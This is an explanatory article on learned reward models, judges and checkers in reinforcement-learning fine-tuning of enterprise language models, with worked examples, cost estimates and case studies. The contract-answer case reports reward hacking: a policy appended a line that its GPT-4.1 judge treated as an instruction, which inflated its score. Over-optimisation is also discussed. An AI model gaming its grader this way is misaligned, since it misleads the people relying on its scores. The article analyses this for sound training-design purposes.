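# Learned reward models in the reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of enterprise language models

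## What a reward model is and how it steers fine-tuning

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's answers during training. Developers of language models train the reward model on examples of better and worse answers, then use its scores in place of human ratings, because people could not keep up with a training run that produces a million or more answers. The language model's training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. This happens during post-training, the stage that turns a model built to continue text into one that people can use for practical tasks.

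An "enterprise language model" can be a model that a vendor sells for business use or one that a company tunes for its own work. Cohere's Command A is an example of the first kind. *Command A* (2025) presents it as enterprise-ready, with support for 23 languages of global business and with on-premises customers in mind. Thomson, which Thomson Reuters announced in August 2026, fits both meanings. It is built on Qwen3.5, an openly available model, according to *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* (Thomson Reuters, 2026). *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) recounts that it began as an internal project at a company with thousands of subject-matter experts, and Thomson Reuters now offers it to business customers. Reward models matter most when a company tunes a model for its own work, because the company has its own idea of a good answer and needs a way to build that idea into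 the training.

A retailer might use a support assistant to answer questions about refunds. (Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* describes a real counterpart, a customer-service model trained on the company's own data, behind an assistant that resolves almost two million customer issues a week.) A customer writes that a kettle bought 35 days ago has stopped working. The retailer takes back unwanted goods for 30 days and refunds faulty ones for a year, once the customer has sent a photograph of the fault. A good reply must be correct, which means applying the one-year rule, not the 30-day rule. It must follow policy, so it cannot promise a refund before the photograph arrives. It must also be usable, so it should make clear where to send the photograph. A reply can easily meet two of these requirements and fail the third.

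### From imitation to trial and score

Most fine-tuning methods start with supervised fine-tuning. Staff write good replies to real questions, and the model learns to imitate them through training that raises the probability it assigns to each successive token (a word or part of one). This teaches the model much of what it needs for tone, format and ordinary refund questions.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes three weaknesses of imitation. The training objective doesn't distinguish important errors from trivial ones, so it can penalise the model about as much for writing "thirteen days" instead of "thirty days" as for writing "sorry" instead of "apologies". It also rewards the model for matching every demonstration, including the poor ones. Finally, the model is trained only on text that people wrote, so when it generates its own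 replies it can drift into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where the quality of its replies can drop.

Reinforcement learning trains the language model on scores instead of demonstrations. The model is called a *policy*, meaning something that assigns probabilities to responses. The policy produces several responses to a prompt, and a *grader*, which is anything that scores a response during training, gives each one a number called the reward. An update to the policy's weights then makes the high-scoring responses more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats with new responses from the updated policy. The grader has to tell a better reply to the customer with the kettle from a worse one, but nobody has to write the ideal reply.

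The training loop can only strengthen behavior that the policy already produces occasionally. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* warns that a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot improve this way. It also advises making the right answer hard to guess. A grader that checked only the verdict, refund or no refund, would reward a random guess half the time, and the policy could earn the reward while applying the wrong rule.

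### The objective and its penalty

If reward were the only thing that counted, the loop would raise it by whatever route the grader left open. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. The policy is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response that the policy π produces to it, and r(x, y) is the grader's score. E stands for the average over prompts and responses, so the first term is the reward that the policy earns on a typical question. π₀ is the *reference model*, the frozen starting version of the policy, normally the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from the reference model's. β is a number, zero or larger, by which the developer sets the price of moving.

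To compute the divergence, one samples responses from the policy and averages the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Small changes in token probabilities compound over a response. If the policy makes every token of a 100-token response 5% more likely than the reference model does, the whole response becomes about 130 times as likely, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 4.9. With β at 0.1, the response loses 0.49 from its reward. This is about half the range if the grader scores from 0 to 1 but negligible if it scores from 0 to 100, so the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the scores.

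The objective also has an exact solution, in theory. The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by e raised to the power r/β, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If two replies are equally likely under the reference model and score 0.8 and 0.2, the best policy makes the higher-scoring reply less than twice as likely as the other when β is 1, but about 400 times as likely when β is 0.1. A reply with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its score, which corresponds to OpenAI's warning about tasks with no initial success.

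Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy exploring, so that it does not collapse onto a single kind of response, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason applies only to learned reward models, which are approximations fitted to a limited sample. When a policy trains against one for too long, its score keeps rising while its answers get worse, a problem called over-optimisation.

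Some developers leave the penalty out. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it when training a model to solve mathematics problems with software tools. This is easier to defend there than it would be for the retailer, because the reward comes from a fixed rule that compares the final answer with a known solution. A change in the policy's prose does not make that rule less reliable.

### Group-relative advantage

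A reward of 0.6 means little by itself, because it may be below the policy's usual reward on an easy question but its best result so far on a hard one. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from each reward, and the difference is called the *advantage*. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the situation makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction.

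Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind the early work on language models, estimates the baseline with an extra network, which costs memory and computation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's own average. The *group-relative advantage* is a response's reward minus the average reward of its group, usually divided by the group's spread. Here are four replies to the customer with the kettle:

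| Reply | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, citing the 30-day limit | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| Promises the money at once, with no photograph | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| Asks for a photograph but gives nowhere to send it | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| Asks for a photograph and links to the upload page | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |

The average is 0.5. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the spread as the square root of the mean squared difference from the average, which here is √0.05, or about 0.224. Dividing each score's difference from the average by the spread gives the last column. (Software that divides by one less than the number of responses when computing the mean gets a slightly larger spread and advantages of ±1.16 and ±0.39.) The update then makes the two replies that ask for a photograph more likely and the other two less likely, even though all four scores were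 positive.

A grader that scores all four replies too high by the same amount does no harm, because the advantages stay the same. If all four replies get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Dividing by the spread is more of a problem. Scores of 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53 would have given exactly the same advantages, so a grader whose scores differ by a few hundredths for no good reason can push the policy as hard as one whose scores reflect a real difference in quality.

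The two algorithms also handle the KL penalty differently. The early PPO work subtracted the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO as first published added it to the training loss, as *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning, points out. In both cases, the penalty pulls the model being trained towards the reference model.

### Reward model, judge and checker

The training loop works the same way wherever the scores come from. Three kinds of grader are common, and papers use their names loosely.

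A *checker* is a program that verifies a response. The retailer could write one that looks up the order, confirms that the reply gives the right purchase date, and tests whether the link leads to the upload page. A checker applies its rule the same way every time, but it covers only what somebody has written as a rule. It does not test whether a worried customer will understand the reply.

A *judge* is a general-purpose language model that grades by following a prompt, with no training on the developer's own labels. The prompt might contain the customer's question, the reply, and an instruction to rate the reply from 0 to 1.

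A *reward model* is a grader trained on examples of better and worse responses. A *scalar reward model* outputs only a number. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues made one by removing the last layer of a fine-tuned language model, which turns the model's internal state into words, and training the rest to output a number. A *generative reward model* writes an assessment before it gives a score or a choice. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) assesses the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them.

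A generative reward model and a judge both produce a paragraph and a verdict, so they look alike from the outside. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" under one heading as two names for the same practice. The word "verifier" is used even more loosely. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* uses it for a fixed rule, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) extends it to a language model that scores written criteria, and *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) uses it for a model trained for the job. For a company deciding what to build, the useful question is whether the grader's standard comes from code, a prompt, or training examples. Three cases test whether that question gives clear answers.

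Suppose the retailer takes a vendor's language model and puts a *rubric* in the prompt, a written list of criteria such as "applies the fault rule to faulty goods". The model now grades by the retailer's standard, and may do so very well, but it is still a judge. If the retailer deletes the rubric, the standard is gone, because the weights are the same ones that every other customer of the vendor uses. Even if the vendor has already trained the model on human preferences, that doesn't make it a reward model, because that training shapes how the model answers, while a reward model is trained to grade.

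If the retailer's support managers mark 5,000 of the judge's verdicts as right or wrong, and the retailer fine-tunes the judge on those labels, the judge becomes a reward model, even if its prompt stays the same. It is a generative reward model if it still writes out its assessment. *Think-with-Rubrics* took this step. It trained a smaller model to decide whether a response met each criterion, rather than using an off-the-shelf model as the grader, to bring the verdicts closer to the reference labels in its data.

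The change of name reflects a change in what the policy learns. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared policies trained against a small generative grader, itself trained on labels, with policies trained against an off-the-shelf model of the same size. When the graders answered without reasoning first, the policy reached a peak rating of 961 with the trained grader and 476 with the off-the-shelf one. When they reasoned first, the trained grader again produced the higher peak, 803, but by step 460 that policy had fallen to 501, while the policy trained against the off-the-shelf model was at 542. In this experiment, training the grader on labels raised the policy's peak rating but did not make the grader safe to train against indefinitely.

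The last case is a classifier that predicts whether a customer will reopen a support ticket. It is a reward model if it takes the customer's question and the assistant's reply as input and the retailer uses a low predicted chance of reopening as the reward. This is true even though it writes no assessment and was never trained on two replies side by side. Its examples of better and worse responses are past replies after which the ticket stayed closed or was reopened. Lambert describes a similar model, the outcome reward model, which learns from results such as success or failure and needs no paired comparisons because each example has its own label.

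A classifier can grade replies only if its input includes the reply. One that receives only the customer's history and the type of product may predict reopened tickets quite accurately and help with planning shifts. But it is useless as a grader, because it would give all four replies about the kettle the same score, and their advantages would all be zero. The classifier also differs from the record of which tickets customers reopened. That record covers only replies sent to customers, whereas the training loop has to score replies that no customer will ever see.

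### Origins

The modern form of the method comes from work on games and simulated robots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) sought to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or specify, such as a backflip. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, asked which was better, fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the policy on that function. The policy needed human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the environment, and the backflip took about an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts, with a published dataset of 64,832 human comparisons. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written originals 61%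 of the time, while a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation was preferred to the originals 43% of the time. The paper attributes part of the advantage to length, since the labellers liked longer summaries and the policy learned to write them. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and trained on a wide range of customers' requests in three steps: supervised fine-tuning, a reward model fitted to human rankings, and PPO against that reward model. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The three steps became the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

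### Reward models in late 2026

*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in the last quarter of 2026. Much of this growth did not involve reward models. For mathematics and code, where a program can test the answer, automatic checkers replaced them. DeepSeek used fixed rules for accuracy and format to train R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of its January 2025 model R1. It avoided a neural reward model because such a model "may suffer from reward hacking", according to the company's report, quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Reward hacking is learned behaviour that earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader.

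Learned graders are still used for tasks that no program can test, but their form has changed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, it replaces scalar reward models with a generative reward model guided by rubrics. The policy itself serves as this reward model, so training improves its grading and its answering together, with only a small set of human annotations. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on rubric scores as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks, and the grader for these tasks is often a judge model with no special training.

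NVIDIA still trains its own reward models. For the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), it trained a new version of its generative reward model, with a penalty on long reasoning to save computation. It used this reward model to compare each response with a fixed one from another company's model. Developers also combine graders in a single reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores, an overall score and program checks. The retailer could do the same, using a program to check the purchase date and a model trained on its managers' judgements to assess whether the customer can act on the reply.

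## The argument for building one's own reward model

A company that tunes a language model by reinforcement learning needs a grader, but it doesn't have to train one. It can write a checker, prompt another developer's model to act as a judge, or download a reward model that somebody else has trained. The argument for building its own anyway has five premises:

1. Much business work has no program that can check it.
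2. The company's standard for a good answer differs from what people in general prefer.
3. An outside judge or an off-the-shelf reward model is inadequate, too costly, too changeable or legally restricted.
4. The company has data that can teach its standard to a model.
5. The company will use the reward model enough to repay the cost of building it.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If the first is false, the company should write a checker instead. If the second is false, a downloaded reward model will probably do, and if the third is false, a judge will. If the premises are independent and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about one in three.

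### Work that no program can check

The retailer's checker could test only part of a good reply, and automatic checkers may have the same limit in most business work. Databricks' *Meet KARL* claims that "nearly all real-world enterprise tasks are hard-to-verify". Databricks sells reinforcement learning for such tasks, so it has an interest in the claim. But *RLBFF* (2025) similarly reports that developers typically reserve automatic checks for problems such as mathematics with a single correct answer, competitive programming, and instructions to use a word a set number of times. Human feedback can cover almost anything people ask of a model.

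Scale, which supplies training data and builds AI systems for businesses, reports contrary results. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops* (Chan, Kalmath and colleagues, 2025) describes two projects. In one, for a global insurance company, Scale trained models to turn plain-English questions into SQL database queries. Experts wrote 506 examples, and the reward depended on whether the model's query returned the same result as the expert's. The tuned model was right 46.9% of the time, against 21.9% for the best untuned model, which had 480 billion parameters. Databricks had similar success on BIRD, a public benchmark for the same kind of task. *A State-of-the-Art SQL Reasoning Model using RLVR* (2025) reports that the company's first submission, trained with checkable rewards, set a new record.

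Database queries suit this method because running a query shows whether it is correct, but contracts are harder. For a global law firm, Chan and colleagues used about 4,000 questions and answers on 30 contracts, all checked by practising lawyers. Their tuned model answered 83.6% correctly, compared with 79.6% for the best untuned model. When a contract did not contain the answer, the tuned model made one up 21% of the time and GPT-5 did so 49% of the time. A model that had learned by imitation from the same data, in which only 5% of the questions were unanswerable, made one up 95% of the time.

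GPT-4.1, rather than a program, checked the contract answers by comparing each one with the lawyers' reference answer, though Scale calls this feedback "verifiable". The policy learned to end its answers with a separate line stating that the user's question was unanswerable, and the judge treated the line as part of its own instructions. By step 300 of training, the original judge scored the policy at 90%. A new judge with a more guarded prompt scored the same policy at 32%, down from 56% at step 100.

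The contract project therefore narrows the first premise without refuting it. Even where no program can check the work, a company can do without a learned reward model if experts can write the right answer in advance. Databricks' *KARL* (2026) shows that a company can sometimes do without the experts too. A model searches a collection of documents and writes both the questions and the reference answers. The reward depends on how many of the reference answer's facts appear in the policy's answer. Training on two kinds of search task raised the average score across six kinds from 52.6 to 58.9.

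Reference answers work for questions about facts. The retailer can list the facts that a reply about the kettle must contain, but one of two replies with the same facts may still leave the customer unsure what to do next. If the retailer cares about differences like this, it needs a grader that can detect them in new replies.

### A standard of the company's own

The investment firm Bridgewater has published some of the clearest evidence that a company's standard can differ from a general one. Its June 2026 paper, *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, covers six routine tasks, such as choosing which news articles an analyst should read. A small company's stock-market listing is financial news, but it is of little interest to an investor who follows whole economies.

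Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT agreed with Bridgewater's investors about half the time when given only a plain statement of each task. Instructions written by the investors raised agreement to the mid-70s in percentage terms, and automatic prompt optimisation did not raise it further. The best frontier model reached 78.2%. Bridgewater then used reinforcement learning to tune an open model, Qwen3-235B, on labels that reflected its investors' judgement. The tuned model reached 84.7%, making 29.8% fewer mistakes than the best frontier model, and cost 13.8 times less to run.

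Written instructions added more than 20 points and training added 6.5, so a company should certainly write its standard down before it trains anything. But the last few points mattered to Bridgewater, whose investors wanted at least 80% before they would trust a system in their daily work. The investors also found it hard to explain their own decisions, and a prompt can include only what an expert can put into words. However, the newest OpenAI model in the comparison is GPT 5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, and a newer model with the same instructions might close some of the gap.

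The study supports the second premise better than it supports the conclusion. Each of Bridgewater's documents had a correct label, so comparing the policy's label with the investors' was enough to grade it, and the firm's account describes no separate reward model. The retailer cannot work this way, because its managers' verdicts on last month's replies do not directly score a new reply. It needs something to generalise from the old verdicts to the new reply, which is what a reward model does.

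Off-the-shelf reward models generalise from other people's judgements. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) object that developers usually train these models on fixed sets of preferences, so the models learn a single implicit standard, even though one task may need a short answer and another a detailed explanation. A company's own reward model has the same problem when the company changes its standards. If the retailer extends its faulty-goods period from one year to two, it can update a judge by editing one line of the prompt, but a reward model that learned the old rule from examples may need new examples.

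### What is wrong with an outside grader

The third premise combines four complaints, and it holds for a company if even one of them is serious. The cost example below covers price.

The first complaint is that outside graders are not good enough. According to Databricks' *Enhancing LLM-as-a-judge with Grading Notes*, judges that apply one fixed prompt to every question do badly on subjects they reason poorly about. Bridgewater's results suggest how large the problem is. Grading an answer in a labelling task takes the same skill as producing one, so a judge that agrees with the investors 78.2% of the time would misgrade about a fifth of the documents. Hu, He and colleagues write in *CE-RM* that judges with high benchmark scores have often proved less effective in actual reinforcement learning.

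Databricks, however, kept the judge instead of training a reward model. Its remedy was to give the judge "grading notes", short descriptions of what a good answer to each question should contain. Writing the notes takes experts some time, but less than writing full answers, and the method needs no training, so a company should probably try it first. The best reason to go on to train a reward model is the experiment described earlier from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, in which the policy reached a much higher peak with a grader trained on labels than with an untrained grader of the same size.

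The vendor of an outside grader may also update or withdraw the model behind it, perhaps in the middle of a training run. Group-relative advantages would cancel a uniform rise in scores, but not a change in what the grader rewards. If a new version gave more weight to politeness and less to the refund rules, it would train the policy toward different behavior, and the company could no longer compare rewards from before and after the update.

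Confidentiality rules out some outside graders. In another version of their report, Chan, Kalmath and colleagues explain that the insurance company could not send sensitive financial data to other companies' models, so they trained and compared only models they hosted themselves.

Contracts are the remaining difficulty. In 2025, the commercial terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all barred customers from using their services to develop competing models. Whether a judge's scores fall under such a clause depends on what the company is training. A refund assistant hardly competes with a general-purpose model, but a legal research model that the company sells to other businesses might. OpenAI's 2023 business terms exempted models meant mainly to classify or organise data, as long as the customer did not distribute or sell them. That exception might cover a scalar reward model trained on GPT-4's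 verdicts, but whether it would cover a policy trained against that reward model is less clear.

When Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA released the HelpSteer2 dataset in 2024, they pointed out that model providers restrict the commercial use of preference data generated by proprietary models such as GPT-4. To avoid these restrictions, NVIDIA paid people to rate the dataset's roughly 10,000 pairs of responses, and released it under a licence that allows commercial use. A company that trains its own reward model still faces the restrictions if its labels come from a proprietary model.

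Microsoft (2026) offers GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions as graders inside its own fine-tuning service, so customers can use a proprietary judge for the purpose the vendor intended, but they then depend on the vendor for the policy as well as the judge.

A self-hosted judge is a better answer. A company can download an openly available model with a suitable licence, run it on its own machines and never change it. No data leaves the company, and no vendor can alter the grader during a run. The only complaints left are inadequacy and perhaps price, so the third premise is much harder to defend than it was when good judges were available only through other companies' APIs.

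### Data that can teach the standard

Most large companies have plenty of records, but these may not include judgements of quality. The retailer may have a million old support conversations without any indication of which replies were good. In Databricks' *Custom Models at Scale*, the company's chief AI scientist, Jonathan Frankle, was asked about training on a company's logged model calls and said he wished it were that easy. He said the logs are useful for finding out what people are trying to do, but the success of reinforcement learning is "90% data", and getting good data takes a lot of further work.

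Buying labels can fail too. Bridgewater first bought labels from vendors whose labelers were not investment experts. The labels were often wrong, so the models trained on them performed poorly. Expert labels cost more and are still imperfect. Scale removed some of the contract questions because lawyers disagreed about the answers. When Chan and colleagues put 500 unverifiable examples back into a training set of 2,750, the model was 5% less accurate after 1,000 steps.

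Bridgewater corrected its labels cheaply by training a model on the non-expert labels and then testing it on the same examples. Where the model's output differed from the label it was trained on, the example was probably difficult or mislabelled, so Bridgewater sent only those examples to its investors. The retailer could do the same with temporary staff and a few support managers. However, the method will miss mistakes that the temporary staff make consistently, because the model will learn to reproduce them and those examples won't be sent to a manager.

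Training a reward model also requires managers only to pick the better of two replies, which usually takes less time than writing an ideal one. The fourth premise is therefore easier to satisfy than it looks from a company's archives. A company that lacks the right data can produce it, but it needs a few hundred hours from people whose judgement it trusts.

### Databricks' TAO and its reward model

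Databricks' *TAO*, a post from March 2025, proposes a way to avoid the labelling altogether. Its method, Test-time Adaptive Optimization, tunes a model from example prompts alone. The term "test-time" is slightly confusing because the method uses extra computation to generate and compare answers only during training, whereas reasoning models do this when people use them. The finished model therefore costs no more to run than the original.

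TAO has four stages. First, the company collects prompts for its task, perhaps from an application already running, and a model generates varied responses to each. Second, a grader scores the responses. Databricks lists reward models, judges and custom rules as possible graders, and its own implementation relies on DBRM, a reward model it trained for enterprise tasks. VentureBeat reports that DBRM puts particular weight on correctness. Third, reinforcement learning tunes the model towards the high-scoring responses. Fourth, people use the tuned model, and their questions become prompts for the next round.

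Databricks compared TAO with ordinary fine-tuning on three benchmarks, using two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Both methods used the same prompts, but only ordinary fine-tuning also used the answers. DBRM had not been trained on any of the three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Prompts | TAO's gain, 8B model | TAO's gain, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | Questions about financial documents | 7,200 | 24.7 points | 13.4 points |
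| BIRD-SQL | Database queries in Databricks' dialect | 8,137 | 19.1 points | 8.7 points |
| DB Enterprise Arena | Enterprise prompts written by people | 4,800 | Positive | Positive |

The table shows gains over the untuned models, and the figures for the first two benchmarks come from VentureBeat. TAO also beat ordinary fine-tuning on all three benchmarks with both models, which is surprising because it uses no labeled answers.

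In a second experiment, Databricks tested whether TAO could improve a model across many tasks at once, using 175,000 prompts covering coding, mathematics, question answering, document understanding and chat. Llama 3.3 70B gained 2.4 percentage points on a broad set of enterprise-related tests, and the older Llama 3.1 70B gained 4.0. Performance improved in every category except coding, where it did not change. These gains are much smaller than those on single tasks, so TAO appeals to companies mainly as a way to tune a model for a narrow job.

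None of this shows how much DBRM contributed. TAO generates many responses, scores them with DBRM and trains by reinforcement learning, whereas the fine-tuned models learned from one fixed set of answers. Databricks did not publish a test that isolates the reward model by running the same pipeline once with DBRM and once with a judge or another company's reward model. The comparison also depends on the quality of the answers used for fine-tuning. The FinanceBench questions in the training set were synthetic, and a model fine-tuned on mediocre answers is easy to beat.

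TAO is also complicated evidence for building one's own reward model, because DBRM belongs to Databricks. The customers who used it supplied prompts but no judgements of their own, and the method still worked on three benchmarks that DBRM had not seen. This is good evidence that a specialised reward model is worth training for Databricks, which can spread the cost over many customers. But it is also evidence that an off-the-shelf reward model can be adequate for an individual customer, which the third premise denies.

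Databricks has since moved towards several kinds of grader. It built TAO into Agent Bricks, a product for creating AI agents, and then added judges that customers can tune, according to BIIA's *Databricks adds customizable evaluation tools to boost AI agent accuracy*. The list of posts by Databricks' *The Mosaic Research Team* includes a model for database queries trained with checkable rewards in July 2025, a "promptable reward model" called PGRM in August and custom judges in November. A promptable reward model is still trained but takes its criteria from a prompt, which would spare the retailer some relabelling when its refund rules change. KARL followed in March 2026, with rewards based on reference answers. Databricks also uses three custom models trained by reinforcement learning in its own products, to parse documents, answer questions from company knowledge and analyse data.

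### Whether it repays its cost

If the retailer tunes its assistant on 10,000 prompts, samples 16 responses to each and goes through the prompts five times, the grader has to score 800,000 responses. This is a realistic size. On its community site, Databricks suggests between 10,000 and 100,000 prompts for a similar procedure, and KARL's second round of training used 12,707 prompts, with eight responses to each.

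The paid judge could be GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1-mini, both of which Microsoft added to its fine-tuning service in April 2026. At OpenAI's launch prices, GPT-4.1 costs $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written, while GPT-4.1-mini costs $0.40 and $1.60. We assume that for each response the judge reads 1,500 tokens, including the customer's question and the refund policy, and writes a 200-token assessment.

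The calculation assumes a scalar reward model with eight billion parameters, running on a single rented graphics processor. The model processes the same 1,500 tokens and generates no text. It is assumed to process 20,000 tokens a second, and the processor to cost $3 an hour. (Thomson Reuters' figures, given below, imply about $2.40 an hour if its final training run used every processor it had.) The last column repeats the calculation for grading a 30,000-token transcript from a multi-step agent.

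| Grader | Cost per run, short replies | Cost per run, long transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | $3,680 | $49,280 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | $736 | $9,856 |
| Self-hosted reward model | $50 | $1,000 |

The reward model is far cheaper to run, but the retailer has to build it first. If managers give 5,000 verdicts at three minutes each, and their time costs $60 an hour, the labels cost $15,000. Assuming an engineer's time costs another $15,000, the total is $30,000. With short replies, the savings would cover that after nine training runs if the alternative were GPT-4.1, and after 44 if it were GPT-4.1-mini. With long transcripts, they would cover it on the first run for GPT-4.1 and on the fourth for GPT-4.1-mini.

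These figures favour the reward model in some respects. The rented processor would sit idle for much of the run while the policy generated responses, and the retailer would pay for that time. Vendors often charge less for text that repeats from one request to the next, such as the refund policy. However, a judge also needs some expert verdicts, though a few hundred may be enough, to check whether it agrees with the managers. A company that has already paid for those verdicts should count only the extra ones as a cost of the reward model.

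Saving money on grading is a poor reason to build a reward model for short answers. A company that runs a few experiments a year would do better to pay for the judge. The savings become a strong reason when the texts are long or the runs are frequent. Otherwise, a reward model is worth its cost only if it grades better than the judge.

A reward model can also be useful after training. It can choose the best of several replies before the customer sees one, or flag doubtful replies for a person to read. Databricks did something similar with KARL, training a small model to predict from an unfinished attempt at a search task whether the attempt would succeed. Using this model to choose between possible next steps, over 17 parallel searches, raised one KARL version's score on a difficult search benchmark from 59.6 to 70.4.

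A reward model used only for training has no more value than the training itself. Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?*, a controlled study from August 2026, compared supervised fine-tuning with further reinforcement learning on tasks that require structured output. It found that room for improvement after supervised fine-tuning does not guarantee that reinforcement learning will help. The retailer should therefore not assume that reinforcement learning will improve an assistant just because it still has many faults. A short trial with a judge as the grader would give the retailer some idea of the possible gain before it asked its managers for 5,000 verdicts.

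### Training on preferences without a reward model

Even if a company's work is hard to check, it judges that work by its own standard and it has good data, it can fine-tune a model without training a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Each pair has two responses to the same prompt and a label marking which is better.

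The idea comes from the objective's exact solution, given in the previous section, which expresses the best policy in terms of the reward. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + c(x)

where π* is the best policy for the reward r, and c(x) depends on the prompt but is the same for every response to it. If one knows the reward, one can work out the best policy, and if one knows the best policy, one can work out the reward up to that constant. So there is no need for two models. The policy's own probabilities, compared with the reference model's, can play the part of the reward.

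DPO then assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, which removes c(x). For a pair in which y⁺ is the better response and y⁻ the worse, the loss is

−log σ( β log [ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log [ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training makes the better reply about the kettle ten times as likely as before and the worse one a tenth as likely. The expression in the large brackets rises to 0.46 and the loss falls to 0.49. The company needs no grader, and the policy generates no responses during training, so the whole procedure is hardly more complicated than supervised fine-tuning.

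In experiments, training a reward model and then optimizing the policy against it tends to work better than training the policy directly on preference data, although there is good theoretical reason to expect no difference. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out that passing the data through a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling new responses from the policy cannot create any. Under fairly mild assumptions, the two methods should therefore produce the same result. The paper's explanation for the gap is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. A reward model can therefore learn the standard from fewer examples than a policy would need to learn it directly, and reinforcement learning then only has to search for policies that do well by that simple standard.

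If this is right, the advantage of a reward model should shrink on tasks where judging is as hard as answering. Bridgewater's labelling tasks are like this. Refund replies probably aren't, because most people can recognise a clear explanation more easily than write one. The experimental evidence is also mixed. *RewardBench 2* notes that better tests of reward models have not brought matching improvements in the models trained against them, and that simpler DPO-type methods reportedly work better in many cases.

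The practical differences may matter more to a company than the theoretical ones. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it gets no feedback on the new kinds of reply that the policy begins to produce as it changes. It also gives the company no convenient way to score future replies or choose between them. The retailer could use a program that checks the purchase date to create more pairs, but DPO has no direct way to combine the program's results with managers' preferences. Reinforcement learning avoids these limitations, but it requires a grader that the policy may learn to exploit.

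The same equation relating rewards to probabilities can also be used with graders, as in KARL's training method. The method samples a group of responses, scores them, and adjusts the policy until β times the logarithm of each response's probability ratio matches its score minus a baseline estimated from the group.

The preference pairs are the expensive part for the retailer, and they can be used for both DPO and reward-model training. The retailer can run DPO first, within days, and then train a reward model on the same pairs if the result isn't good enough.

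### Owning the model but not a reward model

Thomson Reuters went a long way towards independence from outside vendors but did not use a learned reward model. It trains Thomson with a combination of judges and checkers. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues present the project as a demonstration that an ordinary institution can own a competitive model. They want control over the model's values, how private data is handled, what the model costs to run and when it is updated. These concerns about the whole system are much the same as the third premise's concerns about graders.

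The team that developed Thomson never had more than three dozen engineers and scientists or more than 368 NVIDIA B200 processors. The work took three months from the first experiments with the base model. The final training run for the large version lasted three weeks and cost less than $450,000. The average score across the company's tests rose from 73.0 to 78.5, one point below Claude Opus 4.8, but the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9.

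The $450,000 greatly understates the cost of ownership. Chen and colleagues put the total at about $40 million, including staff, computing, payments to experts and vendor partnerships. Most of that paid for reusable research, infrastructure and experiments over much more than three months. The final run accounted for about 1%. A company that budgets only for a training run and a few thousand labels has left out the failed experiments, which usually cost more.

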